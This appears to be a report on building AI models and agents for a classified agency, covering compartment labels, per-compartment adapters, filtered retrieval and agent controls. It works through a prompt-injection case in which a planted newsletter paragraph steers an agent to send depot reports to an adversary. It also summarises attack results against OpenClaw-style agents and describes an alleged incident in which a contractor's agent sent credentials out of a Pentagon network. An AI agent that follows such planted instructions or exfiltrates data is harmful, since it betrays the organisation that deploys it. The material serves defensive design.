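A program can't have a higher label than the person using it. The second rule exists because an agency can vet people but can't fully trust software. If someone with approval for C runs a program that is faulty or that an attacker has altered, the program might copy a C document into an A folder. An agent that follows a planted instruction could do the same.

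When a program combines information, the result takes the higher level and all the compartments:

(level 1, set 1) combined with (level 2, set 2) = (the higher level, set 1 ∪ set 2)

An answer that draws on a Secret {A} report and a Top Secret {B} report is therefore Top Secret {A, B}. Fine-tuning reads documents and writes weights, so a model trained on documents from all three of the agency's compartments takes the label {A, B, C}. Reading the model's answers counts as reading data with that label, so only the 20 users approved for all three compartments may use it.

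If the agency applies the rules strictly, it must also label that model's answer {A, B, C} when somebody asks it to correct a spelling mistake. Labels tend to rise in this way until a person with the authority to lower them reviews the text. The agency can slow this by having users choose a compartment at the start of each session and giving the model only the information needed for work in that compartment.

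The rules protect only secrecy. They allow a public web page to enter a Top Secret system, so they don't keep out poisoned text.

### How official rules treat weights and outputs

US Executive Order 13526 (2009) requires anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", to carry the source's markings over to the new material. A model's summary of a Secret report therefore needs the same treatment as an analyst's summary.

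The order is less clear about model weights. It defines information as knowledge or documentary material in any physical form. A weights file seems to fit that definition if someone can extract passages of a Secret report from it. But the order predates modern language models and gives no test for when a trained model contains a source. For example, a model might have memorised one report but learned only the house style from a thousand others.

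More specific decisions usually appear in security classification guides, many of which are not public. The agency should therefore get a written ruling from its own classification authority before it trains anything. Until it has one, the cautious course is to give the weights the combined label of everything in the training data.

Access control is still needed when a model is trained with a weaker protection such as differential privacy. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Permissioned LLMs* that such probabilistic methods are not good enough for access control, because a user either has access to a body of data or doesn't.

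### Separate models

The simplest design is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each group of users and run each copy on its own machines. Three compartments allow seven such groups: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. An analyst approved for A can reach only the machine with the A model, so no prompt can get a C document out of it. Accreditors already know how to inspect the network rules and logins that enforce this separation.

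Seven copies of the agency's 60-gigabyte model would need 420 gigabytes of disk space, which is cheap. The graphics cards to run them would cost far more, and staff would have to test and update seven models.

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, in *DOMBA*, propose using two models together instead. The software combines their predictions so that the lower of the two probabilities limits the result. If only one model was trained on a secret, the other should give it a low probability, keeping it out of the answer. This could give all 500 users a model that has learned the agency's general style, but a secret in both sets of training data would not be protected this way.

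### One adapter per compartment

An adapter is much smaller than a full model, so the agency can keep one base model in memory and attach whichever adapter the user is allowed to use. A request goes through four steps:

1. The analyst logs in, and the agency's identity system confirms who she is.
2. The runtime looks up her approvals in a list that she can't edit.
3. It attaches the adapter for her compartment and no others.
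4. The model answers, and the runtime gives the answer and the log entry that compartment's label.

Nothing the analyst types affects the second or third step. A jailbreak can still make the model behave badly, but the weights in use have never been trained on data from the other compartments. Jayaraman and colleagues define access control as correct when every answer comes only from weights trained on data the user may read, plus weights that contain no restricted data. Staff can check this by reading the code that selects adapters, but they must also confirm that nobody trained the shared base model on restricted documents.

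Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *AdapterSwap* with public web pages. They trained a separate adapter on each of 21 websites and treated each site as a restricted category. For each test page, the software chose the adapter that seemed most relevant. The researchers gave the model the first half of the page and measured its perplexity on the second half (lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model).

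| Base model | Right adapter available | Right adapter withheld | Best two adapters averaged | Best three adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Withholding the right adapter made the pages much harder to predict, as intended. On three of the four models, a user with access to everything got worse predictions from two averaged adapters than a user without the right adapter got from one. The researchers' description of the averaging results as mostly "reasonable" understates this problem. The software picked the right single adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. A wrong choice gives a poor answer but doesn't leak forbidden information, because the runtime has already removed the adapters the user isn't permitted to use.

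### Three combined adapters or seven trained ones

The 420 users approved for one compartment each need only one adapter. For the other 80, who are approved for more than one, the agency can either train three adapters and combine them when needed, or train seven, one for each combination of compartments.

Jayaraman and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model, using five public datasets divided into 3 to 10 restricted subjects. They measured how much more accurate a model was with the right adapter than with one for other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, an adapter trained on both subjects a user could access raised Llama's exact-answer accuracy by 59 percentage points, compared with 20 points for running two separate adapters at once and 18 for merging their weights into one adapter. On a set of difficult science questions, the gains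 were 31, 9 and 5 points respectively. Running several adapters at once failed badly beyond two subjects, and merging also got worse as the number of subjects grew.

| | Three adapters, combined when needed | Seven adapters, one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Each document goes into one adapter | Each document goes into four adapters |
| Quality for the 420 users with one approval | Full | Full |
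| Quality for the 80 users with more | Probably much lower | Full |
| Removing one document | Retrain one adapter and repeat any merges | Retrain four adapters |
| Growth | One adapter per new compartment | Up to 1,023 adapters for ten compartments |

With 500 users, the agency would need at most 500 combinations, and probably far fewer. Seven adapters are a reasonable number for three compartments. With ten compartments, the agency could train adapters only for the combinations that many people hold and use retrieval for the rest.

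Merging adapters can also leak information. A merged adapter contains material from every compartment used to make it, so it takes the combined label, and a mistake in the selection code could give it to someone approved for only one of them. Merging can also spread a hidden fault. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) cites an attack in which merging a maliciously fine-tuned model with a well-behaved one let attackers extract personal data just by asking for it. If a contractor had poisoned the A adapter, merging it with C could let the contractor reach C's contents through any user approved for both.

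*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) combines the adapters' responses instead. It selects adapters by the user's permissions and by how closely the question resembles the documents each adapter was trained on, then weights the responses by that similarity. Because permissions limit the selection, this design keeps the main advantage of separate adapters. *AC-LoRA* reports matching or beating the leading methods of mixing adapters on two datasets, with strong isolation between them.

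An agency still has to check that the selection code works. Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit in which a tester logs in as different users, sends the same questions and compares the results. If the code works, a membership test should detect a compartment's documents only when that compartment's adapter is active. With one adapter active, these tests scored 0.93 or higher on four of the five datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. On the fifth dataset, whose subjects were very similar, some tests scored as low as 0.77 on Llama.

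These scores show that the software attached the right adapter, but they don't measure how many secrets an attacker could extract. The researchers did only one fine-tuning run per setting, and they warn that their design doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping permissions, which are common in defence.

### Filtering documents before the model sees them

With retrieval, the runtime can apply the analyst's approvals to each search. It looks up her compartments, searches only the passages she may read, and adds the best matches to the model's input. A passage from C can't appear in her answer if neither the input nor the weights contain it.

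Filtering passages by compartment before the search reveals less than filtering them afterwards. Suppose an analyst approved for A asks about the naval fuel depot, and eight of the ten closest passages in the collection come from C. If the runtime searches everything and then removes the forbidden passages, she gets two results and may guess that another compartment has a lot on the depot. If it searches only A, she gets ten. Ranking can also reveal information about other compartments if it uses word counts from the whole collection, so the agency should calculate these counts separately for each compartment.

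A separate index for each compartment makes mistakes less likely than one shared index with a filter, where a fault would expose all 200,000 documents at once. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets* (German, 2026) describes commercial systems that use separate indexes. An analyst who covers Iraq searches a library that contains no documents on China, and the model was not trained on either set of documents. Teams subscribing to Ask Sage, one of the suppliers, numbered 14,000 across 27 US agencies. These descriptions come from vendors, and the article does not measure how often such filters fail.

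Stored answers need the same filter. If the runtime saves an answer for a user approved for C and reuses it when someone else asks the same question, the second user gets the answer without going through the filtered search. Clearing questions and answers at the end of each session, as German says many of these systems do, prevents this but also removes records that investigators might need. The agency could instead keep the questions and answers under the combined label of all their sources.

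Shared workspaces such as those in the Army's CamoGPT complicate the lookup. The runtime should search only the compartments that all participants are approved for. If an analyst approved for A and B asks a question in a workspace she shares with a colleague approved only for A, the runtime should search only A. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) make this case for company systems in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They also warn that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users, and that adding retrieval increases the risk. Filtering the documents is therefore not enough if the model has restricted material in its weights.

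### Models that learn to refuse

The simplest design gives one model all the information and relies on it to withhold what the user may not see. The runtime puts the user's role in the input, and the model is trained or given written rules on how to respond to each role. Access then depends on the model's prediction for each question. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) argues that language models have no built-in way to recognise access boundaries and tend to use all the information available to them. It proposes training them to reason about authorisation before they answer.

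In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested such training on invented organisations with 20 roles each. They created one dataset by dividing a public collection of instructions among the roles, and generated a second artificially. Each dataset had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions, half of which the model should refuse. They tried small classifiers that only decide whether to grant a request, larger language models doing the same job, and language models that either answer or refuse directly.

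*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to control access by changing the model's internal state while it works (activation steering). The method first averages the model's internal states for sample questions from each department to get a reference point for that department. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the model's state is from the reference point for the user's department. It allows the question if the state is close and refuses it if the state is distant. In between, it pushes the state towards the user's own reference point and away from the others. The researchers tested this on 11,000 questions for five company departments, including attacks in which the user pretends to have another role.

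*PERMIT*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes the model's internal state only along the few directions in which it varies most with permission. Its test used about 16,000 documents from a medical dataset and four roles, each with four levels of access.

| Method | Test | Restricted material released |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers | Public instructions divided among 20 roles | 18% to 58% of forbidden requests |
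| Language models that grant or deny | Same | 20% to 31% of forbidden requests |
| Language models that answer or refuse | Same | 24% to 34% of forbidden requests |
| Written rules in the input | Role impersonation, five departments | 28% to 31% of attacks |
| Activation steering by Zhang and colleagues | Same | 8% to 10% of attacks |
| *PERMIT* | Medical documents, four levels per role | 0% to 2.5% of answers |

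The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but it is risky to use any of them as the only barrier around a compartment. In Almheiri and colleagues' test, the lowest rate of answering forbidden questions was 18.3%. At that rate, a user who asked ten of them would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.817¹⁰, if the errors are independent). The models in that test that answer or refuse directly also refused 17% to 23% of permitted requests, so users would lose access to some of their own material.

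Some of the errors may come from the test itself. Almheiri and colleagues assigned public instructions to roles by grouping similar texts, so the line between two roles was often arbitrary. A real boundary between a submarine programme and a payroll office would be easier to learn, but two compartments about the same harbour might be as hard to separate as the roles in the test.

Steering reduced the success rate of impersonation attacks from about 90% with no rules to about 10%, and it slowed responses by only 10% to 25%. In ordinary use, it lowered the rate of violations to below 1%. But that rate counts restricted terms in the answer, so it could miss a secret the model has paraphrased. *PERMIT*'s low leakage rate also comes from ordinary test questions, and a determined user would probably extract more.

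In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues hide a signal of the user's status in subtle changes to the question's wording and train the model to release sensitive information only when it detects the right signal. The signal is harder to imitate than a line stating the user's job, but the model still has to interpret it correctly.

Learned control is useful as a second layer. Retrieval filters work on whole documents or passages, but sometimes a user is allowed to read most of a passage except for a particular name. If staff haven't split such passages, a steered model could withhold some of the names that the filter lets through. The agency should still decide what to put in the model's input as though the second layer did not exist.

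### Keys that unlock an adapter

LOCKET, a system by Shaaban and Elmahallawy, uses a secret key to control which adapter answers. The organisation adds the key, a special token, to the start of each authorised request. When a small trained component called the gate detects the token, it switches to an adapter that may reveal private data. All other requests go to an adapter that masks personal details. In tests on company emails, court cases and reviews, the gate selected the correct adapter every time, and predictions with the key were about as good as those from a model without protection.

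Users can't defeat the gate with a clever prompt, because the gate checks only the token in the first position. But a stolen key works until the agency replaces it, and the design doesn't cover misuse by authorised people. The agency should have the runtime add the key after login instead of giving it to users, who might share it.

The design in Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* goes further by scrambling the model's internal state when the key is missing or wrong, which makes the output useless. Both designs protect a running system better than a stolen one. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume an attacker who sees only the system's answers, but someone who copied the adapter files could load the revealing adapter without the gate.

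### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

A user who reads only permitted information can still uncover a secret by combining items that are harmless separately. This problem is called aggregation. For example, in November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes. In January 2018, analysts noticed that the map revealed the locations of some military bases because it showed the routes of soldiers who jogged around them.

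Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that qualifies for protection and isn't apparent from the separate items. The Bell–LaPadula rules don't account for such connections. Under these rules, a document that combines two Secret {A} reports is still labelled Secret {A}, even if the reports together identify a source whose name is Top Secret.

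Staff can't label every combination of documents in advance. The agency's 200,000 documents form about 20 billion pairs, and even more groups of three. An agent makes the problem more urgent because it can run dozens of searches for one request and combine the results in seconds. A fine-tuned model may also combine facts from thousands of training documents in ways no reviewer anticipated, so its weights might need a higher label than any document it learned from.

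The agency can write rules for combinations it knows are dangerous. For example, a ship's name, a port and a future date might each be harmless alone, but the runtime could send any answer containing all three to a reviewer. It would also need to check earlier questions in the session, or the analyst could ask for the items one at a time. Daily limits on how many documents an account can draw on also slow down anyone collecting information gradually. None of these measures will catch a connection that nobody has thought of.

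### When the labels are wrong

Retrieval filters and adapters rely on document labels, so they enforce a label even when it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 200,000 documents (0.5%) have labels that let too many people read them. If each answer uses ten passages and the mislabelled documents turn up as often as others, about one answer in 20 will draw on at least one of them (1 − 0.995¹⁰), even if the filter works perfectly.

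If labels are too strict, the runtime leaves out documents that the analyst should have had. She can't tell that anything is missing, and nothing in the model's input shows it either.

The Pentagon now plans to use AI on this problem. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a memo of 5 October ordered a small pilot within six months, using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which have been the responsibility of specially designated officials.

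The department has good reasons to try automation. An August notice about ACME described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, frequent over-classification, high error rates and hundreds of officials working with outdated programs. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could help with these errors. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from the larger volume of declassified material. The Pentagon didn't immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

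The fictional agency could sensibly let software raise a document's label by itself but require a person to approve any reduction. Some documents would stay over-classified, but a mistake by the software would hide a report instead of exposing it. The person would also check documents that an adversary wrote, since text inside a document might influence the model that labels it.

Splitting documents into passages for retrieval can introduce labelling errors. A Secret report may contain several unclassified paragraphs, and the indexing software has to label each passage. Each passage should keep the whole report's label unless the author marked the paragraphs separately and the software has preserved those marks.

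### Protecting the weight file

Every control described so far depends on users reaching the model through the runtime. Someone who has the model's files can skip the login, the filters and any limit on the number of questions, and can fine-tune away the model's refusals. Adapters are especially easy to take because they are small. Those in *AdapterSwap* had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model. An adapter of that relative size for the agency's 30-billion-parameter model would fit in about 60 megabytes.

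System administrators can often copy any file on the machines they maintain. An administrator of the server that holds all three adapters therefore needs approval for all three compartments, unless the agency prevents administrators from reading the adapters. It can encrypt each adapter with a different key, have a separate team control the keys, and require two people to release a key. It should also send the access logs to a machine that the administrator can't change. These measures make it harder for one person to steal the weights unnoticed, but two people working together could still do it.

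Disk encryption protects a removed or discarded drive, but not a model in use, because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights in memory to use them. Some newer processors and graphics cards reduce this exposure with confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area that even the administrator's software can't read. Before a key server releases the decryption key, the chip sends the server signed evidence of which software is running. If someone has altered the runtime, the evidence doesn't match what the server expects, and the server withholds the key.

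This hardware protection is useful against a dishonest administrator who works remotely, but weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment to the memory. Machines that use confidential computing therefore still need locks, guards and inspections, and the technology provides less assurance on equipment that leaves the building.

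Information is hardest to protect on a laptop in the field. EdgeRunner AI's platform is designed to run on a laptop without a connection, so staff may be unable to erase a lost one remotely. Disk encryption helps if the laptop is switched off when an adversary finds it, provided the key needs a separate card or code that wasn't lost with it. The agency can also make the key expire after, say, 72 hours unless the user renews it, although a soldier who is out of contact for longer would lose access to the assistant. Neither measure is likely to help if an adversary seizes the laptop while it is running and unlocked.

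The agency should therefore limit what goes on the laptop. Staff can list exactly what the adversary may have if the laptop holds an ordinary model and a retrieval store of 300 documents for one mission. If it holds an adapter trained on 12,000 documents from compartment A, they have to assume that any of them could be partly recoverable, and the adversary can keep questioning the copy for years.

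## Limiting what the agent can do and where it can send data

A chatbot with the fictional agency's reports can only show text to the user, but an agent can also email the reports, write them into a shared file or put them in a request to a website, and the user may not see it happen. Filters and adapters limit what the agent can read, but an adversary's document can still influence what the agent does with the information it has.

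### Three conditions for a leak

An outsider can steal data through a planted document only if the agent reads text the outsider can write, has access to secrets, and can send data somewhere the outsider can reach. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

An intelligence agency can't easily give up the first two, because its analysts read adversaries' documents alongside their own secrets. It has more control over the third, but even a very limited connection can leak data. An agent with no email tool can still send out a few words of a report by including them in the address of a web page it opens.

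The three conditions apply only to data theft by prompt injection. An injected instruction can make an agent delete records even if the agent has no access to secrets, and an analyst can leak a report by pasting it into the wrong message.

Filtering out planted instructions is unreliable because of how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately. Developers can train a language model to favour its user's instructions or mark which text is data, but these methods add the distinction to a system that wasn't built with it. ITPro's *NCSC issues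 urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

The centre suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted program that someone with less access can trick into using its access for them. The agency should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and use ordinary program code to limit their effects.

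### One document's path through the agent

Suppose an analyst approved for compartments A and B asks the agent to summarise the week's port news and draft a message to the planning staff. One document the agent reads is a foreign port authority's newsletter, mostly about dredging and crane repairs. One paragraph contains an instruction, worded like a routine handling note, to send recent reports on the naval fuel depot to a records office. The office's address belongs to an adversary. Suppose also, for now, that the agency's network is connected to the internet.

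| Step | What happens | Safeguard | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search returns the newsletter | The runtime labels it as outside material | The model still reads the paragraph |
| 2 | The model reads it and outputs a search for depot reports | A design that fixes the plan before any model reads the documents | A false claim in the summary |
| 3 | The runtime carries out the search | The analyst's permissions, narrowed to this task | Any depot reports that the task allows |
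| 4 | The model outputs a call to send the reports | Labels that stop outside material from choosing a recipient | A secret in the message the analyst did request |
| 5 | The runtime prepares the message | Approval by a person | A message that a hurried approver didn't read |
| 6 | The message leaves the network | A list of allowed destinations | Data sent through a permitted site |

The paragraph is only text in a file until step 2, when the injection takes effect. After that, the runtime receives correctly formatted tool calls that look the same as legitimate ones. If the model had output a command to run a program, rather than a message, isolated execution would have limited the damage.

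### Whose permissions the agent uses

By default, OpenClaw has all the privileges of the account that installs it. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that OpenClaw can therefore open any file that account can, including the one that holds its own access keys. The agency would create a similar problem by running one agent for all 500 users from an account that can read A, B and C. Any user might then persuade the agent to fetch a C document.

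The runtime should instead work out permissions for each request:

permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what this agent may do ∩ what this task needs

In the port-news example, the analyst may read compartments A and B. The agent may read all three compartments but send messages only inside the agency. The task requires only collecting outside documents and writing a draft, so the runtime refuses the search for depot reports at step 3, even though the analyst could read some of them herself. The task limit matters most for the 20 users approved for everything, because their own permissions rule out very little.

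The same rule stops some insiders. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write to every file on an organisation's machines. An insider with no administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, no matter who asks.

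The agencies also want the runtime to check permissions at every call. If it checks only at start-up, a user who loses an approval could keep using it through the agent until someone restarts the software.

Each agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents. The log can then record, for example, that agent 14 sent a message on behalf of analyst 212. If the agent logs in as the analyst, investigators can't tell which of the two acted, and staff can't block the agent without also blocking the analyst.

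### Credentials and isolated execution

An agent often needs a password to fetch something from another system. If the password is in a file the agent can read, a planted instruction can make the agent reveal it. IMDA recommends giving the agent a meaningless placeholder instead. A proxy, a separate program that handles the agent's outgoing requests, replaces the placeholder with the real password from a secure store. The agent never has the real password, so it can't send it to anyone.

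The real credential should also expire quickly. If it lasts ten minutes, a thief has to use it within that time, whereas a password that staff change every 90 days may be useful for months. Neither measure stops a hijacked agent from making harmful requests through the proxy, because the proxy will attach a valid credential to those too. The proxy therefore has to check that the current task allows each request.

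When the model outputs a program, the runtime should run it in a sandbox that contains only the files for that task, then delete the sandbox. Containers are the usual choice, but they share the host machine's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. IMDA warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough without identity controls, audit logs and limits on outbound traffic.

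The emergency stop, outbound rules and logs should run on a system that the agent can't change. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent switch them off first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also calls for a way to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### Allowed destinations and human approval

The agency should block every outside destination except those on a short list. A firewall can enforce this list, but IMDA prefers a proxy because it can also inspect and record each request and limit how many the agent sends. The list has to cover email, chat, web browsing and the command line, since an agent blocked on one route might try another.

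An adversary can still use an allowed destination to steal data. If the agency allows a file-sharing site because its contractors use it, an adversary can open an account there too and send stolen data to it. Allowing access to only one contractor's folder is much safer than allowing access to the whole site.

Human approval is useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message outside the agency or deleting records. The runtime should enforce this approval, because the model can fail to follow a written instruction to ask first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

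Asking for approval too often makes it worthless. If each of the 500 users' agents made 20 tool calls a day, approving all 10,000 at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours of staff time. Approving only messages to outsiders would take 25 minutes if there were 50 a day. The approver should see the real recipient and attachments, because a hijacked agent could describe its message misleadingly.

### Labels that follow data through tool calls

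The Bell–LaPadula labels record how secret a piece of data is. Each piece of data also needs a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines two items, their secrecy labels combine as before, and the result gets the lower of the two trust labels. The runtime checks both the secrecy and trust labels before each tool call.

One sensible rule is that the agent may never use untrusted data to choose a recipient, a file to delete or a command to run. At step 4, the records office's address came from the newsletter, so the runtime would refuse the call even if the address were on the list of allowed destinations. The planning staff's address came from the analyst, so the runtime would allow that message if its secrecy label permitted it.

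These labels are hard to use with an ordinary agent. The model processes its input as one text, so any part of the output might come from any part of the input. If any of the input is untrusted, the runtime therefore has to mark the whole output as untrusted. After reading one newsletter, for example, the agent could no longer send anything without approval.

### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

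Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues solve this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by using two models. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For the port news, the program would find the documents, summarise them and draft a message to the planning staff.
2. The second model reads the documents but has no tools. It can only return the values that the program asks for, such as a summary.
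3. Conventional software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, this software checks the labels against rules that people wrote.

Only the second model reads the newsletter's paragraph, and that model can't add a search or change a recipient. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

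Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Defences that try to recognise attacks have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates close to zero.

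CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the second model writes. The newsletter could still put a false claim in the summary that the port will close in March. The design also works badly for tasks whose steps come from a document. If an analyst asks an agent to carry out the steps in a captured maintenance manual, the first model can't plan the work without knowing what the manual says. The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct. If a rule allows A reports to go to the wrong group, CaMeL will let them through every time.

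An agency can build a simpler version with two agents. One reads outside documents but has no tools, while the other has tools but never sees the documents. They exchange only fixed fields, such as a date, a port from an approved list and the number of ships. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar split between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The protection weakens if staff add a free-text field, because a planted instruction could pass through it.

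### What operating-system techniques fix

Operating systems have long had to run untrusted programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thinking to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each user may do. The system then has to stay secure even when the model does exactly what an attacker wants.

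Researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three related agents: IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, a deliberately small agent; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. Each attack came from either a person with permission to message the agent or a malicious skill, and counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Type of attack | Attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
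|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings or credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacting outside people or websites | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Altering logs or evading audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, so some of their lower totals reflect missing features.

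Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which doesn't use it by default, resisted none of the five attacks on protected files, settings and credentials, while Nanobot with its sandbox switched on resisted all five. Small mistakes still let the researchers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

Network filtering stopped an attack only if it covered the route the attack used. NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary websites but, like the other three agents, would still message a stranger through its permitted chat service. All four also gave one user's secret to another user.

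Pirch and colleagues think some other techniques would work if adapted. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but these agents put every tool's results into one shared text. A runtime could instead give each tool call a fresh input with only the data it needs. Skills could also declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, although people tend to approve such requests without reading them.

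Nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably treat text as data and ignore any instructions in it. Processors have a comparable protection: they can mark an area of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running. For language models, Pirch and colleagues recommend labelling untrusted data and checking tool calls outside the model.

The researchers' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the choice of model had a negligible effect on many of the attacks. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, all 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, but with GPT-5.5 only 5 did. The researchers hadn't adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably do better. On IronClaw, 6 of the 7 attacks that had worked with the Qwen model also worked with GPT-5.5. A cautious model can therefore hide missing controls in one runtime and make little difference in another.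 An agency that switches to a more obedient model may lose protection it didn't know it was relying on.

### A contractor's Claude agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the allegations of WIRED's unnamed sources. They say that the system holds controlled unclassified information, that several intelligence agencies use it, and that it runs on NIPRNet, an unclassified network connected to the internet.

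The contractor allegedly gave the agent their own login so it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran for two months and appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED didn't name the site but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk because of a flaw that could let attackers take control of coding agents.

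Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the company didn't identify the investigators or say whether it denied that the connection and transfer had happened. The Pentagon said it doesn't comment on the status of its networks.

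Much of the story remains unverified. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, hadn't independently confirmed it. No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the website's flaw, and nobody has publicly explained why the agent would have sent the passwords, so prompt injection may not have been the cause. WIRED's sources say Accenture didn't initially report the incident to the government, but it isn't publicly known whether the 72-hour reporting rule for defence contractors applied. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

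Claude Code is a closed product, so using it sends some of the user's material to the company that hosts the model. An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, but such a model, given the same login and internet access, could also have sent the passwords to the third-party website that allegedly received them. If the sources are right, a list of allowed destinations could have blocked the transfer, and keeping the credentials in a proxy would have left the agent with no passwords to send.

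### What an isolated network leaves open

An agent on an isolated network has no connection to the adversary's address in the newsletter. IBTimes UK describes SIPRNet and JWICS, the Pentagon's networks for Secret and Top Secret work, as isolated. Isolation is probably the strongest single protection against a direct leak, but data still enters and leaves by other routes.

People can also carry data out themselves. In 2010, the US soldier Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of reports from the classified network SIPRNet onto discs. An agent could help an insider find and condense the most valuable material first, and its searches would look like ordinary work. Daily limits for each account and alerts about unusual subjects would help if the log records who made each request.

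Removable media can also bring attacks in. In 2008, an infected USB drive carried malware onto classified US military networks. A captured file on a drive can also contain instructions planted for the agent, and a malware scanner will probably pass them because they are only text. If the agent follows them, it could hide restricted material in a harmless-looking file that someone later copies out. Staff should therefore register every drive and check the contents of outgoing files as well as their names.

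Agencies also transfer data between networks of different classification. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so an agency can bring newsletters into its secret network without opening a way out. Sometimes the agency also has to send a summary back to a less classified network. Software at the boundary can check the file type and search for forbidden words, but a paraphrased secret may contain none of them, so a person who knows the subject should compare the summary with its sources before release.

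Software also moves in the other direction. WIRED noted that staff often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and maliciously on SIPRNet. There is no evidence that this happened in the Accenture case.

A hijacked agent can also do harm without sending anything out. It might change the depot's closing date in a report, copy C material into an A folder or send all 500 users a false order that appears to come from the planning staff. Outbound limits don't prevent any of this, so the agency has to rely on narrow permissions, approval for mass messages and deletions, and logs that the agent can't edit. Other agents should also check its requests instead of accepting them because they come from inside the network.

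### What national agencies advise
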